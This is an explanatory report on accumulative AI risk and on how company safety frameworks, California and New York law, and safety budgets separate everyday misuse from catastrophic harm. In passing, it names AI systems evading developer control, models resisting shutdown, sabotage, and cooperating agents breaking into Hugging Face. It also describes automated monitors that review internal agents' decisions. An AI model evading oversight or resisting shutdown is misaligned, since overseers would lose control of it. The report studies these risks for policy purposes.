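In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues both describe people who hardly fight back. He argues that feedback in both accounts always makes the risk worse. Real societies organise, protest and pass laws. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Countries' institutions also differ so much that they are unlikely to all fail in the same way.

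This is a strong objection to any story of smooth decline, but it is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of accumulative risk includes partial recoveries. Resistance is also not always reassuring, since the machine-breakers' direct impact was short-lived and Jedlička thinks a backlash against AI could turn violent. He also accepts that some paths might end in disempowerment, and warns that societies are not guaranteed to escape again because they have escaped before.

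Small harms can also prompt defences that make a large disaster less likely. Bales acknowledges that dramatic AI accidents might lead to careful regulation, but sets such benefits aside to explore how things could go badly wrong. That is a reasonable way to look for dangers, but it cannot show whether the harmful effects would outweigh the helpful ones. The Grok case had some of both. X restricted the tool within about two weeks of its launch, but Ofcom's investigation was still open nine months later.

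Kulveit and colleagues reply that noticing a problem may not be enough. A company or country that limits its use of AI could lose out to one that does not, so each has a reason to carry on even if all would prefer to stop. Trustworthy AI advisers might warn people that they were losing influence, but a government could still reject the advisers' proposed reforms.

Kasirzadeh considers a different objection, that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly Covid disrupted economies everywhere. But the world also recovered from Covid, and the same connections helped scientists share data and vaccines. A collapse is permanent only if nobody can rebuild. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic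 way to get it back.

### Missing thresholds and probabilities

None of the three models identifies the point at which accumulated harm becomes dangerous. Kasirzadeh leaves setting thresholds to later research and says models of the feedback still need testing against real data. Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points among their open questions.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) estimates a "time to irreversibility". It assumes that institutions lose 8% of their capacity each year, and also tests rates from 3% to 15%. Capacity would halve in about eight years at 8%, 23 years at 3%, and four years at 15%. These rates come from research on outsourcing and skill loss, not from governments that rely on AI. One of the studies behind the 8% figure found that people who relied on AI lost 10% to 15% of a skill each month, which would compound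 to more than 70% a year. The model is useful for exploring assumptions, but its dates are not forecasts.

Direct estimates of the probability are no firmer. Kulveit and colleagues quote the personal judgement of the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that all such probabilities lack a proper basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise models to calculate from. They think eroded trust, inequality and concentrated power are serious dangers, and more important than sudden catastrophes if AI develops like earlier technologies. But they consider these dangers unlikely to be existential.

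Without thresholds, almost anything could count as a step towards catastrophe. High rents, for example, might cause resentment, which lowers trust in government, which weakens the response to an epidemic. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) finds that discussions of AI risk often lack concrete causal pathways from hazard to harm. Longer chains are also less likely to hold. If each of the four steps in the trust example has a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones have, the whole chain has about a 6% chance. At 20% per step, the chance is 0.16%.

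Bales replies that the aim is only to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study, just as NASA examines ways a mission might fail without proving that it will. That is a fair defence of the research, but it does not justify moving a large part of a safety budget, which would require some idea of how much a given project reduces the risk. Still, even 0.16% would be a large probability for the permanent collapse of civilisation, so the weak evidence is worth improving.

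### What would change if the claim were true

The scams that steal the most money might not be the most harmful. Reported losses to AI-related "distress" scams, like the one that targeted Deborah Del Mastro, are tiny compared with those to AI-related investment fraud. But a cloned voice may do more than a fake trading platform to make people doubt genuine calls for help. A funder who accepted the trust argument would therefore give voice cloning and the impersonation of officials more attention than their dollar losses alone would justify.

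The argument also strengthens the case for preventing large shocks. If distrust is dangerous because it would make an epidemic worse, preventing the epidemic also removes that danger. So accumulative risk is not a simple reason to move effort from preventing catastrophes to preventing everyday misuse.

Kasirzadeh wants researchers to give equal attention to superintelligent AI and to the ways social harms combine. She proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI, along with separate bodies that monitor different sectors and share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Bales tentatively favours efforts to counter the concentration of power and to protect people's ability to reason and cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues suggest human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue, but expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps.

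Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning preparations that limit the damage from many different shocks. Their examples include a free press, early warning systems and more technical expertise in government. They write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that resilience also matters for diffuse harms. These measures would be useful even if the accumulative models were wrong, which makes them easier to justify than measures whose usefulness depends on one long chain of events.

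### How researchers could test it

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) explain in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that gradual harm is hard to detect because there is no single dramatic event, many other causes affect the same people, and researchers have to choose what to measure and for how long. They also warn that repeated use of AI is not harmful in itself. In one study they cite, people felt less lonely right after using AI companions. Someone who grows isolated while using a chatbot may have turned to it because they were already lonely.

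The trust argument is easier to test than most. Researchers could survey the same people every few months and check whether those who encounter a deepfake or cloned voice later trust genuine messages less than similar people who do not. They could also show realistic fakes to only some participants in an experiment, then send everyone a genuine warning and record who acts on it. If both groups acted on the warning at the same rate, or the difference vanished within weeks, the argument would be much weaker. Adding a simple way to verify the warning would show whether better checks can restore trust.

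A society's ability to cope is harder to measure, because it has many parts. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes first defining the outcome, such as resilience to a particular shock, and then identifying the capacities and resources that should influence it. For an epidemic, these might include spare hospital beds and how quickly people follow health advice. Emergency exercises could show whether these capacities are getting better or worse.

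To measure gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in how people use language models. It suggests that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone even if the teams' output reflected human values less well. None of these measures can yet distinguish useful help from a harmful loss of influence. A manager who follows good advice from an AI system may still be fully in control, so researchers would also need to check whether she can overrule the system and whether she ever does.

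## Where do company policies and laws draw the line between ordinary and catastrophic harm?

OpenAI's main safety framework covers dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. California's law sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, all from a single incident. Both thresholds exclude most AI fraud and sexual abuse. Companies' usage policies, ordinary criminal law and deepfake laws cover those harms, and can apply when there is only one victim.

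### The three companies' frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three dangers, each with two levels: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing risk, for example by giving someone with basic technical training real help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases such a model. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of threat, for example by helping an expert develop a new biological weapon, and OpenAI must have safeguards even during development.

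Reaching a risk level can delay a company's training and increase the computing power it needs. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training in August after finding that its upcoming Astra model might be Critical for cyberattacks. The company also required a new form of monitoring for its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to the computing power they need. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first.

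OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023. In November it was still rating new models on the same three dangers, according to the ratings quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, described catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. This is close to OpenAI's threshold, but it covers only harm caused by AI. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The current version, 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, relies more on a public safety roadmap and regular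 risk reports. Version 3.0, from February 2026, named four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones that could do far more damage than Covid, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, now at version 3.1, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, "harmful manipulation", automated AI research and misalignment. It sets "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. Version 3.0 described the misuse levels in terms of additional expected harm "at severe scale" rather than a number of deaths or dollars, which leaves more room for harm spread over many victims. Ordinary scams are still unlikely to qualify, since Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had sharpened the levels to identify the critical threats that need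 the strictest controls.

| Policy or law | Where the line is | Dangers it names |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, as examples (2023 version) | Known and new chemical and biological weapons, sabotage, automated research (version 3.0) |
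| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | "Severe" harm, with no figure | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion, from a single incident | Weapons, crimes by unsupervised AI, loss of control |
| EU code of practice | Significant impact on the EU market, with no figure | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control |

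Under these thresholds, purely financial harm has to be much larger than harm from deaths to count as catastrophic. At the $8.3 million per death used earlier, California's 50 deaths are worth about $415 million, less than half of its $1 billion financial threshold. If OpenAI's "thousands" of deaths and "hundreds of billions" of dollars mean 2,000 deaths and $200 billion, the deaths are worth $16.6 billion and the financial threshold is about 12 times as high.

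### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets all five of these criteria:

1. *Plausible*: someone can identify a way in which advanced AI would lead to severe harm.
2. *Measurable*: tests can show how close a model is to making that harm possible.
3. *Severe*: the harm could reach the line of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. *Net new*: nobody could have caused this outcome with the tools of 2021, at the same scale, with the same attackers or for the same cost.
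5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can put it right.

Fraud easily meets the first two criteria. Criminals already use AI for it, and the phishing experiments by Heiding and colleagues show that researchers can measure how well a model carries it out.

Severity is the hardest criterion for AI-involved fraud to meet. By the highest survey-based estimate, Americans lose $8.2 billion a year to AI-involved scams, so their losses would take about 24 years to reach $200 billion. Worldwide losses, roughly $33 billion a year, would take about six. OpenAI doesn't specify a period for adding up the damage, so whether fraud counts as "severe" depends partly on how many years the analyst includes.

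AI-enabled fraud could meet the "net new" criterion even though fraud is ancient, since the criterion also covers outcomes that are new because of their cost. A lone criminal who can hold thousands of personal conversations at once for a few dollars is doing what would have taken a building full of workers in 2021.

Fraud fails the last criterion more clearly. The losses build up over months, and banks, police and AI companies can respond during that time. Some victims also recover part of their money.

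Sexual deepfakes are a harder case. A picture that has spread through a school is very difficult to withdraw, so the harm to the victim may well be irremediable. Whether it is also "severe" depends on whether "grave injury" includes lasting psychological harm, which OpenAI's definition doesn't settle. If the term includes such harm, and only 1% of the 1.2 million children in UNICEF's figure suffered it, that would be 12,000 children, well into the thousands. If it covers only bodily injury, hardly any of them would count. Even on the broader reading, deepfakes might fail the "net new" criterion, since people were already making fake nudes in 2021, though with more effort.

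OpenAI says it handles many smaller harms outside the framework, and that it set a high threshold so the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. That aim is reasonable for a process that can halt a model's development, but the threshold means the framework's list of dangers is not a ranking of all the harm OpenAI's models do.

### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of the dangers in the first version of its framework. It removed persuasion in April 2025, saying that it did not fit the new criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions across society, such as standards for labelling where a picture came from. OpenAI now handles persuasion through rules for how its models behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

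AI safety specialists were divided over the 2025 changes as a whole, with some praising the clearer risk categories and others expressing concerns (Fortune, 2025). Five months later, Google did the opposite on persuasion by adding a category for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

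OpenAI's reasons are strongest for propaganda, because a false article does its damage through the people and platforms that spread it, and testing a model before release cannot show how many people the article will reach. The reasons are weaker for private persuasion. A developer can measure before release how well a model persuades one person, as Gressel and colleagues did in their week-long experiment, and that ability matters for romance scams as well as politics.

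Harmful manipulation has since come back in a second framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal obligations. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists manipulation next to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control because the EU's code of practice does. It has three levels of danger for each of the other risks but none yet for manipulation, which OpenAI calls "exploratory" and still thinks is better handled by monitoring after release. So the company now assesses manipulation but has not said what result would stop it from releasing a model.

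### What usage policies do

The usage policies that customers accept when they sign up with OpenAI or Anthropic ban fraud, harassment and sexual abuse. Neither policy sets a minimum amount of harm, so one threatening message is enough to break it.

The two kinds of policy also work at different times. A frontier framework applies mainly to a model before release, when the company tests it, decides how dangerous it is, and may delay it. Usage policies deal mainly with customers once people are using the model. The company trains the model to refuse some requests, looks for suspicious activity and closes accounts. This suits fraud, because a scammer has to repeat the crime to earn a living from it and each attempt is another chance to get caught, but it would be a poor defence against someone who needs only one good answer about a virus.

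OpenAI's framework lists refusals, usage monitoring and access limits among its protections against catastrophic misuse, and all three also work against scammers. The main difference is that OpenAI's rules require it to stop development if the protections fail for a Critical danger, whereas if they fail for fraud, it can improve its filters and keep selling the model. OpenAI has not published a number of fraud victims that would force it to stop.

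### A reply as a policy

A model usually cannot find out who sent a suspicious request. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, therefore has the model imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the reply that would be best across all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that the model should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are fine to answer even if most senders have bad intentions, because they could do little harm with the answer.

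The constitution gives no formula, but the reasoning can be written as an inequality. The model should refuse when

p × u × H > (1 − p) × B

Here *p* is the share of senders who mean harm, *u* is the uplift (how much the reply raises their chance of succeeding), *H* is the harm if they succeed, and *B* is the reply's benefit to each of the other senders.

Take a request for help with a failed step in growing a dangerous virus. Suppose one sender in a million wants to start an epidemic, and the reply raises that person's chance of succeeding by one in 1,000. The epidemic in Righetti's scenario kills 2.5 million people, which is about $21 trillion of harm at $8.3 million per death. The expected harm per request is then:

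0.000001 × 0.001 × $21 trillion = $21,000

If the reply is worth $20 to an honest student, the model should refuse even if only one sender in 500 million wanted an epidemic, since the expected harm of replying would still be about $42. These inputs are guesses, but the model should refuse even if their product is 500 times too high.

A user might ask a model to write an email in which a bank asks a customer to update an address. Suppose one such user in 20 is a scammer who would use the email to try to steal $500 from one person, and the model's help raises the chance of success by one percentage point. The expected harm per request is 0.05 × 0.01 × $500, or 25 cents. If the email saves each honest user $2 of work, the expected benefit is 0.95 × $2, or $1.90, so the model should write it.

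The answer changes if the scammer can reuse the email. If they sent it to 100,000 people and one in 2,000 paid $500, it would bring in $25,000. With the same one-point uplift, the expected harm per request rises to $12.50, and the model should refuse. The company can't tell from a single conversation how often someone will reuse the text, but it can if it sees thousands of similar requests from one account. That is a good reason to answer most such requests and rely on monitoring to catch bulk senders. The company could not safely do the same with the virus.

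Nearly everyone who asks an AI to undress a photograph of a classmate means to do something harmful, and the benefit to the rest is close to nothing, so refusing is right even if the harm per picture is small. Anthropic's constitution has a short list of things Claude must never do whatever the circumstances, which covers sexual abuse material involving children as well as weapons capable of mass casualties. The company's absolute rules therefore do not follow the line between ordinary and catastrophic harm in its framework for catastrophic risk.

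The inequality also depends on what other companies do. If a rival's model would answer the same question, the uplift from one more answer may be close to zero. Under OpenAI's framework, if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledges the change, and stays more protective than the rival. Without the last condition, companies could keep using one another's weak protections to justify loosening their own until none of them refused dangerous requests.

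### The laws on catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state. According to GovAI, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all build partly on companies' voluntary frameworks.

For a risk to be "catastrophic" under SB 53, a model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it, arising from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways:

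- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

OpenAI uses two different thresholds to separate ordinary from catastrophic harm. The financial threshold in its Preparedness Framework is at least 100 times as high as the one in its legal compliance framework, which uses California's figure of $1 billion. The compliance framework also gives "greater than 50 fatalities" as one example of severe harm, while California's law counts serious injuries as well as deaths.

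The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, and the harm did not have to come from a single incident. A developer might therefore have had to add up the thefts its unsupervised agents committed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amended version follows California's definition, which requires a single incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

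The EU draws the line less precisely. Its AI Act defines a systemic risk partly by a model's reach and by effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. It doesn't require a minimum number of deaths or that the harm come from a single incident. Companies can show that they comply by signing the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider other risks, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. A company could conclude that these are systemic risks of its model, but OpenAI's compliance framework lists only the four.

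### The laws on sexual deepfakes

Laws on sexual deepfakes focus on harm to individual victims. The Take It Down Act, an American federal law from May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

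Removal on request works one picture at a time, while CCDH's estimate implies that Grok made an average of about 540,000 sexualised images every 48 hours during its worst period. Victims also cannot request the removal of pictures they do not know about. The law covers publication, so it does not apply to someone who makes a fake and keeps it.

Since early December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or sexual abuse material involving children. The Act is less strict about models that might help someone make a weapon, which developers may sell as long as they assess and reduce the risk. The difference makes sense under the inequality above, because banning an undressing app affects almost no honest users, while banning a model with knowledge of biology would affect millions.

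Prosecutors can already charge scammers, since fraud is a crime whether or not it involves AI. But neither SB 53 nor RAISE requires a company to assess how much its model helps ordinary scammers, and there is no equivalent law for fraud.

### A billion dollars in 20,000 scams

Suppose criminals use AI models to steal slightly more than $1 billion from 20,000 people, about $50,000 each. Under SB 53 this is not a catastrophe, because it is 20,000 incidents. The same sum lost at once may be one, depending on who was in charge:

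| Case | Single incident? | Did the AI act without oversight? | Catastrophic under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many criminals use chatbots to defraud 20,000 people | No | No | No |
| One gang uses a chatbot to trick a bank out of the whole sum | Yes | No | Probably not |
| An unsupervised AI agent tricks a bank out of the whole sum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An unsupervised AI agent defrauds 20,000 people after one instruction | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |

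The Binance theft was worth $6.3 billion, more than six times the financial threshold, and was plausibly a single incident. But if humans directed the attack throughout, the requirement in the third column would exclude it from the definition.

The last row is the hardest to classify under the rule. An epidemic also consists of many separate injuries, and people would call it a single incident because it starts with one release of a virus. By the same logic, 20,000 thefts that start with one instruction to one agent could be a single incident. SB 53 doesn't define "single incident," so a regulator or court may have to decide such cases, which will become more common as agents take over more of the work of running scams.

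The rule has good practical reasons behind it. Without it, every popular model might count as catastrophic. If AI-involved scams cost Americans $8.2 billion a year, a developer whose models played a part in an eighth of those losses would pass $1 billion every year, as would the makers of telephones and email if the law applied to them. Regulators couldn't use a threshold that every large company had already passed to decide which new models to worry about. Adding up scams would also require someone to decide how much of each loss AI caused. And with fraud, regulators have time to study one year's scams and change the rules for the next.

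One objection to the rule is that it ignores how well the victims can absorb a loss. A bank that loses $1 billion can spread the loss over its shareholders and insurers, but many of the 20,000 people would lose most of their savings. The scattered losses therefore probably do more harm, even though the rule doesn't count them. The rule also gives companies a reason to put their best testing into single incidents, because they have to publish their assessment of those and nothing about the total. Harms that weaken a society gradually, as in Kasirzadeh's account, would never appear in such an assessment, because no single incident would be large enough.

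Despite these objections, the single-incident rule is a sensible way to decide which models need special precautions before release, because those precautions are most valuable where a regulator could not react in time. It is a bad way to decide which harms deserve attention at all, so legislators could keep it for pre-release precautions and separately require large developers to publish how many accounts they close for fraud and sexual abuse, how quickly they act, and how well their models do in standard tests of scam writing. These figures would not measure the total harm either, but they would let outsiders compare companies on everyday misuse, which the present laws on catastrophe do not make possible.

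## How do AI companies, governments and funders divide their safety effort?

No leading AI company appears to publish a budget that separates everyday misuse from catastrophic risk. Outsiders have to rely on figures for staff, publications and computing power, and on grades from expert reviewers. By these measures, all safety work combined gets about 3% to 16% of a company's effort, but they show very little about how companies divide that work between the two kinds of harm.

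### Staff

The best-known headcount comes from Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026), who called it a rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* and wrote that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

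About 200 of the 373 worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. Mentat points out that the count has no clear definition of safety work. An engineer who builds a filter for scam messages might count as safety staff at one company and product staff at another. If the count missed 300 such people, the true share would be about 6%.

Everyday misuse grows with the number of users, so the number of safety staff per user may be a more useful measure than their share of a company's employees. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, or about four million for each of OpenAI's 200 safety staff. Grok has an estimated 83.5 million monthly users, or about 28 million for each member of a three-person safety team. But testing a model for dangerous knowledge of biology takes much the same work whether the model has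 a million users or a billion.

The headcount doesn't show how the 373 people divide their time, because it counts an investigator who closes scammers' accounts the same way as a researcher who studies whether models deceive their developers.

### Publications

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. The analysis used a language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety. By these estimates, the safety share of Anthropic's output fell over the years, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly.

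The fall in Anthropic's safety share does not necessarily mean the company did less safety research. It now writes more about products such as its coding tool, which lowers the share even if the number of safety posts stays the same. It also publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment site, which the analysis left out. Google DeepMind's share looks low partly because the company publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots. The samples are also small. OpenAI's averages about six posts a year, so moving one post from "safety" to "other" could change a year's share by 17 percentage points.

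Companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so safety probably makes up a larger share of their published research than of all the research they do.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss and colleagues studied a much larger collection of papers on generative AI. They found that safety and reliability made up 16% of corporate papers and 12% of academic ones, after adjusting for authorship. Only around 15% to 35% of the papers on testing and evaluation dealt substantively with problems that arise after a model's release, which is when people use it for fraud and harassment.

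This is some evidence that published research neglects everyday misuse, but safety work done before release is not always about catastrophic risk. A company can test how well a model writes phishing emails before releasing it, and it has to watch for questions about making viruses long after release.

An earlier survey, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024), sorted papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It found none specifically on multi-agent safety, which concerns the risks that arise when AI systems interact. Two years later, hundreds of cooperating agents broke into Hugging Face. Companies can evidently give a lot of attention to catastrophic risk in general and still neglect an important part of it.

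Anthropic's *Research* page sorts its posts by team, with 50 on alignment, 39 from the Frontier Red Team (which tests the limits of what models can do), 35 on interpretability (how models work internally) and 30 on societal impacts. It lists no research team for fraud or sexual abuse. Anthropic does have a Safeguards team for such misuse, but much of that team's work is building filters and closing accounts, which produces few papers. Counting publications therefore overstates the amount of research on future dangers relative to daily enforcement.

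### The Future of Life Institute's grades

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Three of the index's six subjects matter most here:

| Company | Current harms | Existential safety | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
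| Anthropic | B- | D+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | C |
| Meta | D- | F | C- |
| Z.ai | C- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Seven of the nine companies did better on current harms than on existential safety, and xAI and Mistral failed both. These grades don't necessarily show that companies put more effort into current harms, because they measure results against standards that are not equally hard to meet. Developers have well-tested ways to make a model refuse harmful requests, but nobody yet knows how to control an AI system far more capable than people. A company could therefore spend most of its safety budget on that problem and still get a D on existential safety.

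The pattern also disappears with framework scores as the measure of catastrophic risk. The leading companies' frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic harm, and OpenAI, Meta and xAI all scored higher for their frameworks than for current harms. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Mistral scored the same on both. Only the three Chinese companies scored lower for frameworks, largely because none of them had published one.

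The "current harms" category also differs from distributed misuse. Its grade draws on four sets of benchmark results and on evidence about watermarks, privacy, protection against tampering, military use and the handling of serious incidents. xAI's F partly reflects the sexual images Grok made, and Meta's D- partly reflects a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. But no company's grade includes an estimate of how many people scammers cheated using its models. One reviewer called this part of the index "not a fully representative assessment of current harm".

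The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report about themselves, and it let reviewers decide how to weight the evidence. The index is still useful for comparing companies. Anthropic had the highest or joint-highest grade in all three subjects shown here. A reviewer found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which is consistent with the headcount.

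### Computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team called Superalignment 20% of the computing power the company had already secured, spread over four years. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Both of its leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month that OpenAI had never delivered the 20%, according to people familiar with the team.

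The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because the amount was fixed while the company was growing very fast. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing power grows about threefold a year. At that rate, 20% of 2023 spending would equal 0.7% of 2026 spending.

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a measurement of how the company allocates its computing power. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for AI companies to slow down together. Anthropic said it chose this measurement because computing power is among the inputs to AI research that outsiders could most easily verify (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

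Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its computing power for research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The total excludes the computing power Anthropic uses to serve customers.

Anthropic considers the 6% figure conservative, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. It excludes research that improves both safety and capability, as well as the computing power for safety classifiers, the models that check conversations for signs of misuse. Safety research also needs less computing power than training a leading model, so the share of staff time spent on safety could be much larger.

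Leaving out the classifiers matters a lot when comparing the two kinds of harm, because the classifiers guard against both and run whenever a customer uses a protected model. A company could double its spending on them without changing the 6% figure.

News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 describes it as the share of research done by AI systems that goes to safety, while EconoTimes describes it as the share of all research computing used by research that AI systems do. Neither description separates work on everyday misuse from work on catastrophic risk.

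A small share can still be a lot of money. Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research and development, and the July share held for the whole quarter, about $300 million went to safety research. The half is an assumption, but if research and development received only a tenth, the safety figure would still be about $60 million.

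OpenAI has more recently put some of its resources into monitoring its own models. It moved resources towards safety after the break-in at Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). The new monitoring needs an extra 20% of computing power, the same figure as in the 2023 promise, but monitoring a training run is a safety precaution, not research into control. It also does almost nothing about scams, because the monitored models have no outside customers yet.

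### Reports, teams and a paused release

Companies' actions against misuse are sometimes better evidence than their statistics. OpenAI regularly publishes reports on the accounts it has banned, and the Future of Life Institute lists this practice among the company's strengths. In October 2026, The Record reported that OpenAI had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. The Iranian operators had used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets.

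Anthropic publishes similar reports. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. It also described a chatbot for romance scammers with more than 10,000 users a month.

These reports show that both companies have people who look for abuse and find it. They are much weaker evidence of how much abuse gets through, or how many people look for it, because the companies choose which cases to describe. A foreign influence campaign makes a more interesting case than thousands of nearly identical scam messages, even if the messages do more harm.

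OpenAI also publicises work on both kinds of harm. Its *Safety* page lists a community safety report with new protections for teenagers, dated 30 October 2026, and a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, dated ten days later. Anthropic's stated goals lean towards the long term. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company against five goals, starting with solving the technical problems of AI safety, and none of them mentions fraud or sexual abuse. But some of the work it describes helps with both kinds of harm. Security specialists used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software, any of which petty criminals or hostile states might have exploited.

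Anthropic's figures on its own AI agents show how scarce human attention is. IT之家 reports that an automatic monitor checked more than a billion decisions by these agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flags around 100,000 records of the agents' work each week, and only the 50 or so with the highest priority reach a person. Hiring more reviewers would let people check more of these records, but those reviewers would then be unavailable to work on misuse by customers.

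The costliest recent decision was Anthropic's. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would hold back the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. It would also delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In August, Anthropic had seen no need to pause, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026).

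A company loses sales when it holds back a finished model, so that decision is stronger evidence of its priorities than a published report. But it doesn't show whether the company is more concerned about everyday misuse or catastrophic risk, because withholding a model keeps it from both scammers and people trying to make a virus.

### Governments

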